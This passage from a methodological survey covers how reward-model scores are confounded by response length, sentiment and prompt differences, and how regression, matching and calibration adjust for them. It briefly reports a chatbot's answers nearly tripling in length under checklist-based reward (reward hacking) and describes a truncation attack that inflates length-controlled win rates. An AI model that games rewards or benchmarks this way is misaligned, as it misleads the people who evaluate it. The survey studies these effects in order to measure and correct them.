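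Even "the same answer, but 100 tokens shorter" could describe many different texts. An editor could cut the greeting, an example or a safety warning, and the reward model might score the three results very differently. Rewriting instructions can be similarly ambiguous. Reber and colleagues observe that "more helpful" and "more helpful, providing additional relevant information" define different attributes, and the longer instruction is close to a request for more words. Wibisono and Wang (2026) conclude in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* that the researcher must specify in advance which part of a text is content, which must stay the same, and which part is style, which can change. In their example, a lecturer who rewrites a course description to attract more students can make it more direct or more concrete, but cannot change the subject from Bayesian statistics to organic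 chemistry.

Content and style cannot always be separated. When a feature occurs only with the trait under study, Fong and Grimmer suggest either measuring the feature and adjusting for it or treating it as part of the trait. Adjustment requires some overlap between the groups on that feature. If a collection contains no cold condolences, a researcher can write some, or can define the group as warm condolences and accept that the gap in reward scores includes any effect of warmth.

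## Correlations between reward scores, length and sentiment in unaltered responses

The simplest way to study a reward model is to have it score existing text and look for patterns in the scores. In unedited text, longer responses may also be more thorough, and warmer responses may answer different questions from cooler ones. A correlation found this way can help predict which responses from the same source will score well, but it does not show how many points a given response would gain if somebody made it longer or warmer.

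### Length and what graders look for

In an early example, *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on Anthropic's preference data, used it to score 4,000 responses from a chatbot, and plotted the scores against the logarithm of length. Longer responses tended to score higher. They call this correlation strong but give no coefficient. They think length is a confounder that accompanies the qualities people want, perhaps because annotators lean towards longer answers, and that the reward model learns it as a shortcut.

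The plot fits that account, but it would look much the same if this chatbot's longer answers were better. The responses also appear to come from many prompts. If answers to prompts that call for long responses generally score higher, that would add to the correlation even if length made no difference between two answers to the same prompt.

A length correlation can also come from the grading criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a chatbot whose reward came from checklists, where some items require something to be present in the answer and others require something to be absent. During training, the average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Across 500 prompts at eight stages of training, longer responses satisfied more of the "presence" items, but length had essentially no relationship with the "absence" items. Longer answers also make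 more claims, each of which may be wrong. Annotators who mainly notice what an answer includes could teach a reward model the same pattern even if they don't care about length, though the paper establishes only the correlation.

### Abstracts from eight academic fields

*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao et al., 2025) uses average reward scores to test for unfairness between social groups. Tests of bias often swap "he" for "she" in an otherwise identical prompt. Song and colleagues object that users rarely state which group they belong to and that different groups ask different questions, so they wanted a test that allows for both.

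Song and colleagues used academic fields as their groups and collected 2,000 papers from each of eight: physics, mathematics, computer science, economics, electrical engineering, system science, quantitative biology and quantitative finance. Each prompt asked for an abstract for a paper with a given title, and the response was the paper's real abstract. Eight reward models scored all 16,000 pairs. The researchers define a model as fair if it gives every group about the same average score when the true quality is equal. They assume equal quality here because experts wrote all the abstracts.

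None of the models passed. The F statistic, which compares the spread of the field averages with the spread within each field, is about 1 when the fields do not differ. For these models, it ranged from 70 to 518. In a follow-up test, 23 to 26 of the 28 pairs of fields differed significantly, depending on the model. Song and colleagues interpret this as systematic and widespread unfairness.

With 2,000 abstracts per field, even modest differences produce a large F. The size of these differences is easier to judge from the share of the score variance that lies between fields, which can be calculated from F and the number of abstracts.

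| Reward model | Rank on RewardBench | F | Share of variance between fields | Normalized maximum difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1 | 428 | 15.8% | 12% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 2 | 70 | 3.0% | 10% |
| GRM-llama3-8B-sftreg | 8 | 135 | 5.6% | 82% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 12 | 233 | 9.3% | −112% |
| Eurus-RM-7b | 16 | 156 | 6.4% | 40% |
| tulu-v2.5-13b-preference-mix-rm | 19 | 385 | 14.4% | 263% |
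| RM-Mistral-7B | 22 | 270 | 10.6% | 111% |
| Mistral-RM-for-RAFT-GSHF-v0 | 23 | 518 | 18.5% | 87% |

The last column shows the study's own measure of unfairness, which is the highest field average minus the lowest, divided by the overall average. This measure depends on where zero falls on a model's scale. If two fields average 1 and 2 points, the measure is 67 per cent. Adding 10 points to every score lowers it to 9 per cent without changing how the model ranks the responses. The figure of −112 per cent is negative because that model's average score is negative.

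Song and colleagues conclude from this column that the best reward models are also the fairest. The share of variance, which does not depend on the zero point, only partly supports this conclusion. Among seven of the models, the share tends to be higher for those ranked lower, but Nemotron, the top-ranked model, has the second-highest share.

The differences between fields are too large to be due to chance, but they do not necessarily mean the reward model is unfair. No two fields share a prompt, so each gap includes any arbitrary difference in scores between their sets of prompts. Song and colleagues also report no adjustment for length or tone. If biologists write longer abstracts than mathematicians, or economists call their results "striking" more often, a reward model that responds to length or enthusiasm will score the fields differently even if it does not respond to the field itself.

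Expert authorship does not rule this out, because an expert can write a two-line abstract. It also does not make all the abstracts equally good answers to their prompts. The reward model's input includes the title but not the paper. When the title states the main result, the abstract will look like a good answer, but almost any number theory abstract would look equally plausible after a title such as "A note on a problem of Erdős".

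Nemotron's field averages correlate at 0.82 to 0.99 with those of five other models. Song and colleagues take this as a sign of a shared bias from similar training data and methods, but a shared response to length would produce the same agreement. The correlation is negative for ArmoRM (−0.26) and Eurus (−0.74), so not all models share the pattern.

Whether such gaps do harm depends on how developers use the scores. A low average for economics makes no difference when a system picks the best of several answers to the same economist's question. But a developer who filters a mixed dataset by raw score would keep fewer examples from the low-scoring fields, whatever the reason for their low scores.

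Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared groups without giving them different prompts. In one part of the study, seven reward models scored each answer option for 493 questions from American opinion surveys. Elle turned the scores for each question into shares:

share of option c = exp(r(q, c)) / Σ exp(r(q, c′))

where the sum runs over all the options c′ for question q. Adding a constant to every score for a question leaves the shares unchanged, which removes the prompt shift. Elle then measured how closely the shares matched the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models largely agreed on which groups they matched best (an average rank correlation of 0.67), and the closest match was with people from the American South with less formal education.

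Overall agreement with people varied mostly by model. Part of that variation may come from the scale of the scores, because doubling all of a model's scores makes its shares more extreme. Elle also reports no adjustment for the length or tone of the answer options, so a reward model that gives cheerful options higher scores would seem to match the opinions of whichever groups tend to choose them.

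Malik and colleagues grouped responses by the chatbot that wrote them. They could not control for differences in quality between the chatbots, so they compared the reward models with each other on the same responses. Reward models ranked text from the language model they were built on slightly higher than other reward models did. Differences in the length or quality of the chatbots' answers cannot alone explain this result, because every reward model scored the same answers. Length could still explain it if, for example, the reward models built on the wordiest chatbot also gave the most extra credit for length.

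### SEAL: 19 labels and two reward models

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) estimates which features of a dialogue go with higher reward scores. It uses Anthropic's preference data, which contains 160,800 pairs of dialogues. The two dialogues in a pair usually differ only in the assistant's last reply. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, labeled each dialogue for 19 features. The data is supposed to teach two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17, including eloquence and sentiment, are "spoiler features" that a reward model might learn by accident. Two reward models from the OpenAssistant project, only one of which had been trained on this dataset, then scored all the dialogues.

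Revel and colleagues fitted the equation

r(x, y) = αₓ + Σ βₖ·tₖ(y) + e

where tₖ(y) is the value of label k for response y, βₖ is the number of points that go with that label, and αₓ is a separate constant for each prompt. With two responses per prompt, this is equivalent to comparing the responses within each pair:

r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) = Σ βₖ·[tₖ(chosen) − tₖ(rejected)] + e′

Only labels that differ within a pair affect the estimates, and prompt shifts drop out. This removes the main problem with comparing academic fields. The longer version of the paper, *SEAL* (2024), lists the estimates, of which these bear most on style:

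| Label | Points before training on the dataset | Points after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −0.85 | 2.09 |
| Helpful | 0.79 | 1.08 |
| Eloquent | 1.40 | 0.81 |
| Sentiment, per step | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Refusal | −0.12 | 0.61 |
| Coherent | 0.23 | −0.38 |

Sentiment has three values (negative, neutral and positive), so a positive reply scores 1.53 points more than a negative one whose other labels are the same, which is more than the 1.08 points associated with being helpful. The label records only the direction of sentiment, so we can learn little about intensity from these estimates.

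Revel and colleagues stress that training shifted the model towards harmlessness and away from eloquence. The increase for sentiment is harder to interpret, because the models before and after training may use different scales. Dividing the points for sentiment by those for helpfulness removes this difference. One step of sentiment was worth 75 per cent as much as helpfulness before training and 71 per cent afterwards. Training on the dataset therefore did not clearly make sentiment more important, and most of the association existed beforehand. The replies that people chose were also more positive, with an average sentiment of 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, against 0.13 for those they rejected.

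To check for features that overlap too much to separate, Revel and colleagues used the variance inflation factor:

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

Here R² is the share of one label's variation that the other labels can predict. They dropped any label with a VIF above 5, meaning the others predict more than 80 per cent of its variation. The published estimates cover 15 labels and leave out four. Two of those four are lists of topics and of targets of discrimination. The other two rate the assistant's coherence and human-likeness over the whole conversation, and nearly duplicate the labels for its last reply.

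This check only covers features that somebody labeled, and length is not among them. Leaving it out shifts the estimate for sentiment to approximately

estimated points for sentiment = true points + b·δ

where b is the reward per extra token and δ is the number of extra tokens that go with one step of sentiment when the other labels are equal. If b were 0.003 and positive replies ran 50 tokens longer, 0.15 of the 0.77 points would belong to length. The same applies to eloquence and helpfulness, which probably go with length more closely than sentiment does. *SEAL* does not report δ. On b there is some evidence: *One Bias After Another* found that the OpenAssistant model favors wordy answers to mathematics questions, whereas several newer reward models penalize them. The omission has therefore probably inflated the estimates for features that go with longer replies.

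The yes-or-no labels are coarse too. In 73 per cent of the pairs, both replies received the same labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, yet one may well have been more helpful than the other. If the more helpful reply also tended to be more positive, the equation's estimate of the effect of sentiment would include some of the reward for helpfulness.

The negative estimate for coherence probably results from this kind of entanglement, since there is no obvious reason for a reward model to penalize coherent replies. More strangely, good vocabulary on the human's side is associated with 0.21 extra points. When both dialogues in a pair contain the same words from the human, this label can differ only because GPT-4 Turbo judged those words differently next to a different reply, so the labels seem to reflect more than the attributes they name.

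Revel and colleagues also had two smaller models, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, label 1 per cent of the data. Their labels for harmlessness and coherence largely agreed with GPT-4 Turbo's, but those for sentiment and eloquence were in some cases entirely uncorrelated with them. The smaller models may just be bad at classifying tone, but the estimates for sentiment and eloquence still depend heavily on how GPT-4 Turbo labels those attributes, and the standard error of 0.006 for sentiment does not reflect that dependence.

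The study ends with a test in which Mistral 7B rewrote a random 1 per cent of the pairs. Its instructions were to change only vocabulary and grammar and to keep the meaning, intent and intensity of every sentence, but some replies came out more positive and others less so. The reward model agreed with the human choice in 74 per cent of pairs before the rewriting and 71 per cent after it. According to the study's summary, making replies more positive increased disagreement with human choices, but the instructions did not ask for more positive replies.

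Revel and colleagues then estimated which changes in labels were associated with a loss of agreement and found significant effects only for sentiment. The odds of losing agreement were 1.13 times as high when the chosen reply had become less positive, and 1.12 times as high when the rejected reply had become more positive. (The paper's text has "chosen" in both cases, but the second estimate belongs to the rejected reply.) These effects are small. If 10 per cent of pairs would otherwise have lost agreement, odds 1.13 times as high would raise that to about 11 per cent.

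This result points in the same direction as the 0.77 points from the main analysis, and comparing a reply with its own rewrite holds much more constant than comparing two different replies. But the researchers did not choose which replies would become more positive, and the rewriting may have changed other things too, including length, which this analysis also leaves out. Some of the apparent changes in sentiment may also come from inconsistent labeling.

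### Responses of a single token

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contained about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma, including word fragments and bits of computer code. Because every response was one token long and the prompt stayed the same, neither length nor prompt shifts can explain differences in the scores.

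Christian and colleagues took sentiment from two word lists, one that sorts words into positive and negative and another, AFINN-111, that rates them from −5 to 5. Positive words scored higher on average than negative ones. They then fitted separate slopes of score against rating for positive and negative words, which they show in a chart without listing the values. The slope was steeper for positive words in eight of the ten models, and the average difference between the two slopes was statistically significant (t(9) = 2.6). On average, then, moving from a mildly to a strongly positive word raised the score more than moving from a strongly to a mildly negative one.

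They repeated the test with "best" in place of "greatest", and nine of the ten models had a steeper slope for positive words. With "worst", negative words scored higher instead, and their slope was steeper on average, although only five of the ten models had a steeper slope for negative words.

The reversal means that most of the effect comes from whether the word answers the question, because a general preference for positive words would have favored them under all three prompts. "Love" is a sensible answer when the prompt asks for the greatest thing, and "murder" when it asks for the worst. In both cases, the models distinguished more finely among suitable answers than among unsuitable ones. Sentiment here describes the subject of the answer rather than its tone, since a single word leaves little room for a warm tone.

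Reward models may still tend to score negative words lower. In a search for high-scoring strings of two or three tokens, one model gave 9.4 points to the best answer found for "greatest" and 4.6 to the best found for "worst". Scores for different prompts are not directly comparable, so a fairer measure is the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring strings found for each prompt. That gap was 22.0 points for "greatest" and 17.1 for "worst", so the difference remains, at least in this model.

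Christian and colleagues also tested whether the models favor common words, and the results changed when they adjusted for sentiment. Before the adjustment, more frequent words scored significantly higher in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". But common English words tend to be positive. After the adjustment, the effect remained significant in only two models for "best" and five for "greatest", but rose to eight for "worst". Sentiment had explained part of the apparent preference for common words under the positive prompts and hidden part of it under the negative prompt. The sentiment slopes are not adjusted for word frequency, so they may be somewhat too steep for the positive prompts.

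The study compared the models' rankings with those from a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. The rankings agreed only moderately, with an average rank correlation of 0.29. The visitors put "Universe" first, while the models gave it an average rank of 320. Five of the ten models put "Unconditional love" at the top. This suggests that the models overvalue emotional concepts, although the visitors are not a representative sample and also saw pictures.

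Length and the direction of sentiment don't explain every preference between words. One of the ten models, built on Llama, ranked "freedom" first, while another from the same developer, built on Gemma, ranked "LOVE" first, though the two words are equally short and both clearly positive. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found the same contrast in the underlying chatbots. It scored words by how strongly a Llama chatbot favored them over a Gemma one, and "Freedom" and "Love" came out at opposite ends for all three sizes of Gemma it used.

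## Comparisons adjusted by regression, matching and calibration

Researchers can adjust for length and warmth when they analyze the scores, without changing the responses or the reward model. They can estimate how many points are associated with extra length or warmth and subtract them, or they can compare only responses that are similar in both. Both approaches work best on pairs of responses to the same prompt, and both need some pairs in which the usual difference in length or warmth is absent or reversed.

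### A paired regression, step by step

Suppose chatbots A and B have answered the same prompts. For each prompt, the researcher subtracts B's reward score from A's, then does the same for length and for sentiment intensity. Anything the prompt adds to both scores drops out. The researcher then fits

D = α + β·ΔL + γ·ΔS + e

where D is the difference in score, ΔL the difference in length, ΔS the difference in sentiment intensity and e whatever is left over. The intercept α is the predicted score difference for a pair with equal length and equal intensity, so it is the adjusted gap. The direction of sentiment needs a term of its own, built the same way.

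Here are five invented pairs, without noise so that the fit is exact:

| Prompt | ΔL (tokens) | ΔS | D (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.2 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 200 | 0.0 | 0.80 |
| 3 | −50 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 150 | 0.4 | 1.05 |
| Average | 80 | 0.2 | 0.64 |

Least squares gives α = 0.2, β = 0.003 and γ = 1.0. The raw gap of 0.64 splits into 0.2 for the group, 80 × 0.003 = 0.24 for length and 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.2 for sentiment. A researcher should report both the raw gap of 0.64 and the group term of 0.2, since only the group term adjusts for length and sentiment.

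If the researcher centers ΔL and ΔS by subtracting their averages, as people often do before a regression, the intercept becomes the raw gap again. The researcher must also always subtract in the same direction, A minus B. Preference data usually come sorted into chosen and rejected responses, and an intercept fitted to "chosen minus rejected" measures the gap between those two groups rather than between the chatbots.

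The slope β depends on whether A's lead is larger for the prompts where A wrote more. It can reflect more than length, because A may write more when it has more useful information to give. A researcher with several answers per model and prompt can check this by comparing one model's answers to the same prompt. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of replies to people in crisis, makes this comparison. Within a task, the correlation between score and log word count was 0.43 across all replies and 0.26 across three attempts by the same model, so some of the higher figure probably comes from differences between models. The benchmark's developers still expect a length adjustment to overcorrect, because clinicians want replies to include a crisis line or a safety plan, which makes them longer.

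### How certain the intercept is

Pairs from the same prompt are not independent observations. If each of 500 prompts supplies four pairs whose errors correlate at 0.5, the variance of the average gap is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 times what a formula that assumes independence gives. The 2,000 pairs then carry about as much information as 800 independent ones, and the formula's standard error is about 37 per cent too small. The simplest remedy is a bootstrap over prompts, which draws prompts at random with replacement, keeps all the responses to each prompt together, refits the whole regression, and repeats this a few thousand times. The spread of the intercepts then includes the uncertainty in the slopes.

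*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of language models that grade medical answers, compares answers to the same question under the same judge. It adjusts for the model that wrote each answer and the answer's position in the list, and clusters its confidence intervals by question. On one set of questions, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better (95 per cent interval 1.20 to 1.43). On a set of simulated conversations, the difference was 1.66 places at two turns and 3.00 at six. The intervals are narrow, but they measure only sampling error, so they do not show whether the judges favoured length itself or the longer answers were better.

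### Curves, interactions and overlap

To allow the effect of length to level off, the regression can use the difference in log length, log L_A − log L_B. Transforming the difference itself is riskier. For example, a squared term such as (ΔL)² keeps its sign when A and B are swapped, but every difference between them should change sign. Sentiment may also need more than one slope. Christian and colleagues found steeper slopes among positive words than among negative ones in most of their models, which is a reason to try separate slopes on the two sides of neutral.

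The two groups may also earn different rewards for the same extra token. In that case the researcher can add the average length of each pair, L̄, measured from a chosen length ℓ:

D = α + β·ΔL + δ·(L̄ − ℓ) + γ·ΔS + e

If A's score rises by b_A per token and B's by b_B, then β is the average of the two slopes and δ is b_A − b_B. The intercept is now the gap at length ℓ. For the invented chatbots whose scores rose by 0.004 and 0.002 points per token, this equation shows the reversal that a single gap would hide. In real data, prompts that draw long answers from both chatbots differ from those that draw short ones, perhaps by being more technical, so δ may reflect the subject as well as the length.

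Regression adjustment doesn't help if no pairs come close to equal style. Ghazaryan and Dönmez had an extreme case in their pronoun sentences. Swapping the pronoun changes the length by the same amount in every pair, so a regression cannot separate the effects of length and pronoun. In less extreme data, the researcher should count how many pairs have A shorter than B, how many have A less intense in sentiment than B, and how many have differences close to zero on both measures. The last count matters most because A may be shorter in some pairs and less intense in others without ever being both in the same pair. The intercept is then an extrapolation, even though each measure looks fine alone.

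### Comparing responses of similar length

Before regressions became common in this field, Singhal, Xu and colleagues used a simpler method, stratification, in *A Long Way to Go* (2023) to test whether reinforcement learning makes a chatbot's answers better or only longer. They sorted answers from before and after training into buckets 20 tokens wide, took the difference in average reward within each bucket, and averaged these differences, weighting each bucket by its number of answers. The result is the reward gain at roughly equal length.

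| Training data | Average tokens, before and after | Reward gain | Gain at similar length | Share at similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (long answers to questions) | 100, 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| Stack (technical questions) | 203, 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4% |
| RLCD (dialogues) | 59, 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2% |

By this measure, the shift to longer answers accounts for 98 per cent of the gain on WebGPT, 47 per cent on Stack and 73 per cent on RLCD. The Stack answers began close to the length limit, so they could not get much longer.

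The WebGPT figure relies on a small overlap in length, since few answers from before training were as long as those from after it. Singhal and colleagues repeated the analysis with a stronger penalty on drifting from the original chatbot, which held the average WebGPT answer to 120 tokens. The share of the gain that occurred at similar length rose to 15.1 per cent, so longer answers still explained most of the gain.

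The length-only training mentioned earlier used a reward that peaked at 156, 250 or 120 tokens, depending on the dataset. Language models acting as simulated annotators then compared the trained chatbots' answers with the original chatbot's. The length-trained chatbots beat the original 56 per cent of the time on WebGPT, 59 per cent on Stack and 64 per cent on RLCD. Chatbots trained on a real reward model beat it 58, 58 and 63 per cent of the time, respectively.

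The judges' liking for long answers does not fully explain these results, because training for length also changed something else about the answers. When Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight answers from the original chatbot, those answers won only 48 per cent of the time on WebGPT and 52 per cent on RLCD, although they were longer than the length-trained chatbots' answers. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the drift penalty ruled out repetitive padding and so pushed the chatbot towards more descriptive answers. In these settings, using a reward model added little to what training for a crude length target achieved.

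Matching goes further than buckets by pairing each response with one of nearly the same length. Ghazaryan and Dönmez used both matching and regression to check one of their findings about stereotypes. Most of their reward models scored a coherent but stereotypical sentence above an irrelevant one, and the irrelevant sentences happened to be shorter. For the regression, they modeled wins instead of points:

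log-odds that the irrelevant sentence wins = β₀ + β₁·(difference in tokens)

Here β₀ is the preference at equal length. For the matching, the researchers replaced each irrelevant sentence with one from another item, and the replacement had the same number of words as the original in at least 98 per cent of cases. Negative values in the table mean that the model prefers the coherent sentence.

| Reward model | Raw | At equal length | Matched sentence | Raw, with an added instruction |
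|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-8B | −1.897 | −1.919 | −2.158 | −2.730 |
| ArmoRM-8B | −1.864 | −1.805 | −2.023 | −2.528 |
| INF-ORM-70B | −2.308 | −2.283 | −2.738 | −2.570 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.234 | 0.341 | 0.314 | −1.926 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | −2.879 | −2.830 | −3.165 | −3.725 |

Across all the StereoSet comparisons, the equal-length adjustment changed the log-odds by at most 0.11. The matched sentences changed them somewhat more, perhaps because they also differ in content from the sentences they replaced, but no sign changed. Length is therefore a poor explanation of the finding. Prompt format had a larger effect, shown in the last column. When the prompt explicitly asked for a continuation of the text, InternLM2-7B's score changed by 2.16, about twenty times as much as under the length adjustment, and its preference reversed. An analyst who controls for length but tries only one prompt format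 may miss the larger effect.

A strong effect of length does not always produce a large adjustment either. In another of their tests, which compares more and less pleasant situations, all five models favored the longer text, by 0.07 to 0.14 in log-odds per token. But the two sides had similar average lengths, 14.4 and 14.7 words, so accuracy at equal length stayed within 0.03 of the raw accuracy.

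Modeling wins rather than points also avoids the problem of scale. Ghazaryan and Dönmez's bias measure, the average distance in points between female and male versions of a sentence, was 26.975 for Eurus-RM-7B and 0.002 for ArmoRM-8B. Intercepts in points from these two models would look equally incomparable, however well the researcher had controlled for length.

Controlling for length can also test conclusions about chatbots. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores and used it to select a chatbot's answers. A language-model judge preferred these answers to those selected with an ordinary reward model in up to 59 per cent of comparisons, and stricter control for length did not change the result qualitatively. This supports the claim that the judge was not merely preferring longer text. But a subset closely matched on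 length is usually small and can be unrepresentative. If one chatbot is normally wordy, the matched pairs come from prompts on which it happened to be brief, and its advantage may be different on other prompts.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The best-known regression of this kind adjusts a ranking of chatbots. AlpacaEval puts 805 instructions to a chatbot and to a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, and has a version of GPT-4 Turbo judge which answer is better. The chatbot's score is its average probability of winning. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if the chatbot's answers were as long as the baseline's. They treat length as an unwanted mediator, and model the judge's preference as

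P(chatbot wins) = σ(θ + φ·tanh(ΔL / s) + ψ·dₓ)

Here θ is the chatbot's advantage over the baseline, ΔL is the difference in length, and s is the standard deviation of those differences. The tanh function flattens out for large values, so a huge difference in length counts little more than a large one. The last term adjusts for the difficulty dₓ of each instruction. After the equation is fitted, the length term is deleted and the probabilities given by the remaining terms are averaged over the instructions. This average is another form of the paired regression's intercept, adjusted for the mix of instructions.

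The form of the length term guarantees that a baseline compared with itself scores 50 per cent, and that swapping the two chatbots turns a win rate of 70 per cent into 30 per cent. The drawback is that the term depends only on the difference in length, so 200 extra characters count the same on top of 100 as on top of 3,000.

To test the adjustment, Dubois and colleagues told chatbots to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate rose from 22.9 per cent when concise to 64.3 per cent when verbose, while its adjusted rate rose only from 41.9 to 51.6 per cent. They also compared rankings with those from Arena's human votes, and tried two alternative corrections. One divides the win rate by a function of the length difference. The other averages the win rates from two groups of prompts, those where the chatbot wrote more than the baseline and those where it wrote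 less.

| Measure | Rank correlation with Arena | Variation across length instructions | Points gained by cutting answers short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Divided by a function of length | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Average of two strata | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The last column describes an attack that exploits poor overlap. The attacker takes a chatbot's answers, keeps the few that are good and about as long as the baseline's, and cuts the rest to a few characters. Every short answer is then terrible, so a regression attributes the losses to shortness and predicts a good win rate at equal length. Without protection, the attack raised a win rate from 3.7 to 25.9 per cent. Dubois and colleagues added a mild penalty on large values of φ, so that the regression attributes losses to the chatbot before it attributes them to length,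 and the attacked win rate fell to 12.2 per cent. The stratified average has no such protection, because one stratum contains only the few good answers.

The rise in rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 is the main evidence that the correction brings the ranking closer to human judgment. This evidence is suggestive but not firm, because the comparison covers only 38 chatbots and a bootstrap test of the difference gave p = 0.07. The correction can also be the wrong size even when the rankings agree. Hu and colleagues found that human voters favored concise answers far less often than length-controlled AlpacaEval did, so the adjustment seems to have gone too far on those answers. Arena voters may also reward length themselves, so closer agreement with them shows that GPT-4 Turbo overvalued length relative to the voters but does not show that the corrected ranking is free of length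 bias.

### Subtracting a fitted length curve

AlpacaEval's equation requires the identity of the chatbot that wrote each answer. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) correct individual reward scores without that information. They assume that a score is the sum of the reward the response deserves and a bias that depends only on its length. To estimate the bias at a given length, they take the scored responses closest to that length, weight the nearest ones most heavily, and fit a straight line through them. They repeat the fit a few times with less weight on responses that lie far from the line, then subtract the line's prediction from the score. Because each length gets its own line, the estimated bias can follow a curve across lengths.

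Subtracting the whole curve is right only if the reward that responses deserve does not vary with length on average. Huang and colleagues state this assumption and concede that it can fail, for example if every prompt asks for the most concise answer possible. They offer a multiplier that an analyst who knows the assumption is wrong can use to remove more or less of the curve.

They tried the method on 33 reward models with RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. Their headline result, an average gain of 3.11 points, came from applying a fixed penalty of 0.001 points per character and then the curve. The curve alone gained 2.93. The average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02, and the few models that got worse lost about a point at most.

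These gains overstate what the method would do elsewhere, because the correct response in RewardBench tends to be the shorter one. Always picking the shorter response gets 60 per cent of its pairs right, and 90 per cent in its hardest chat category. Almost any correction against length therefore helps a model that scores longer responses higher. Huang and colleagues got the best results when they removed 1.4 times the estimated curve, which makes the average model score shorter responses higher.

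Their second experiment, which does not have this flaw, used eight reward models with a strong length bias to rank 184 chatbots on the AlpacaEval instructions. After calibration, the rankings agreed better with Arena and with length-controlled AlpacaEval, about as well as when Huang and colleagues applied AlpacaEval's own regression to the same reward models. The fixed penalty of a thousandth of a point per character did less well here. It had little effect on Eurus-RM-7B, whose scores are spread over a very wide range. That model's win rates still varied by 37.8 per cent between concise and verbose versions of the same chatbots, compared with 11.8 per cent with the fitted curve.

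Huang and colleagues also used the calibrated scores to choose training examples for two chatbots, using two reward models for each. Length-controlled win rates were about 7 to 10 points higher than with training on the raw scores, and the average answer length fell from 2,100–2,440 characters to 1,780–1,870.

A researcher who borrows this method to compare groups should change one thing. The curve has no term for the group, so it can absorb the very gap under study. Suppose A's responses deserve one point more than B's and average 100 tokens longer, but length has no effect on the score. If lengths within each group have a standard deviation of 50 tokens and the groups are equally large, a straight line through all the responses has a slope of

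(¼ × 1 × 100) / (50² + ¼ × 100²) = 25 / 5,000 = 0.005 points per token

Subtracting the curve fitted to all groups together removes 0.5 points, half of a real difference between the groups. Fitting the curve separately within each group, or including a group term in the fit, avoids this.

### Why one length curve can fail within a prompt

A pooled curve mixes two patterns, how scores differ between prompts and how they differ between answers to the same prompt. For example, in *PIKA* (2025), a project to build training data, a reward model scored five answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Length and score correlated at 0.31 over all the answers. Length also mattered within prompts, but the longest answer won in only 30.8 per cent of them, compared with the 20 per cent expected by chance, and the chosen answers were on average just 7.5 per cent longer than the rejected ones.

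Paired differences remove the pattern between prompts, but the slope can still vary from prompt to prompt, and there is good reason to think it does. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), which uses language models to grade flattery in chatbot responses, reports a correlation between length and flattery of 0.18 overall, 0.55 where the user claims authority, and −0.16 where the user seeks praise, since the most flattering replies there are short and effusive. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of how people rate chatbots, length mattered more when the prompt was long or the topic controversial. Neither study concerns reward models, but a reward model trained on such judgments could easily learn the same variation.

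If the slope for a prompt is unrelated to how much longer A's answer is, the variation in slopes averages out and does not bias the intercept. The intercept is biased when A writes more on the prompts where extra length raises the reward more. Suppose the two chatbots would score the same on every prompt at equal length. On half the prompts, A writes 300 extra tokens that add 0.004 points each, for a lead of 1.2. On the other half, it writes 100 extra tokens that add 0.001 points each, for a lead of 0.1. A single line through these two points has a slope of 0.0055 and an intercept of −0.45, so B wrongly appears clearly better.

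The remedy is to let the slope differ between kinds of prompt, with the kinds chosen before looking at the results, and to average the intercepts. A separate slope for every prompt would be better, but two to five answers per prompt are too few to estimate one reliably. A multilevel model is a reasonable compromise, since it estimates a slope for each prompt and pulls the unreliable ones towards the average. If the adjusted gap changes sign when the slope is allowed to vary, the data do not support a claim about which group the model scores higher at equal length.

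### Penalties around a reference length

Some medical benchmarks use a fixed price per character. The idea comes from HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's test of answers to clinicians' questions. As *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula, for a score between 0 and 1,

adjusted score = score − 0.0000294 × (length − 2,000)

so an answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, and each further 1,000 characters cost about 0.03. The report's own model averages 4,400 characters and loses about 7 points on a scale of 100, while GPT-5.6-sol averages 3,100 and loses about 3. The adjustment thus widens the gap between them from roughly 12 points to 16.

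*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* adapts this method. To estimate the length correction, its developers fitted a line relating average score to length across the concise, default and detailed answers described earlier, separately for each of the two models and two levels of difficulty. The four slopes ranged from 0.042 to 0.079 per 1,000 characters and averaged 0.058. The reference length was the median default answer, 1,151 characters for standardized cases and 1,730 for real laboratory reports.

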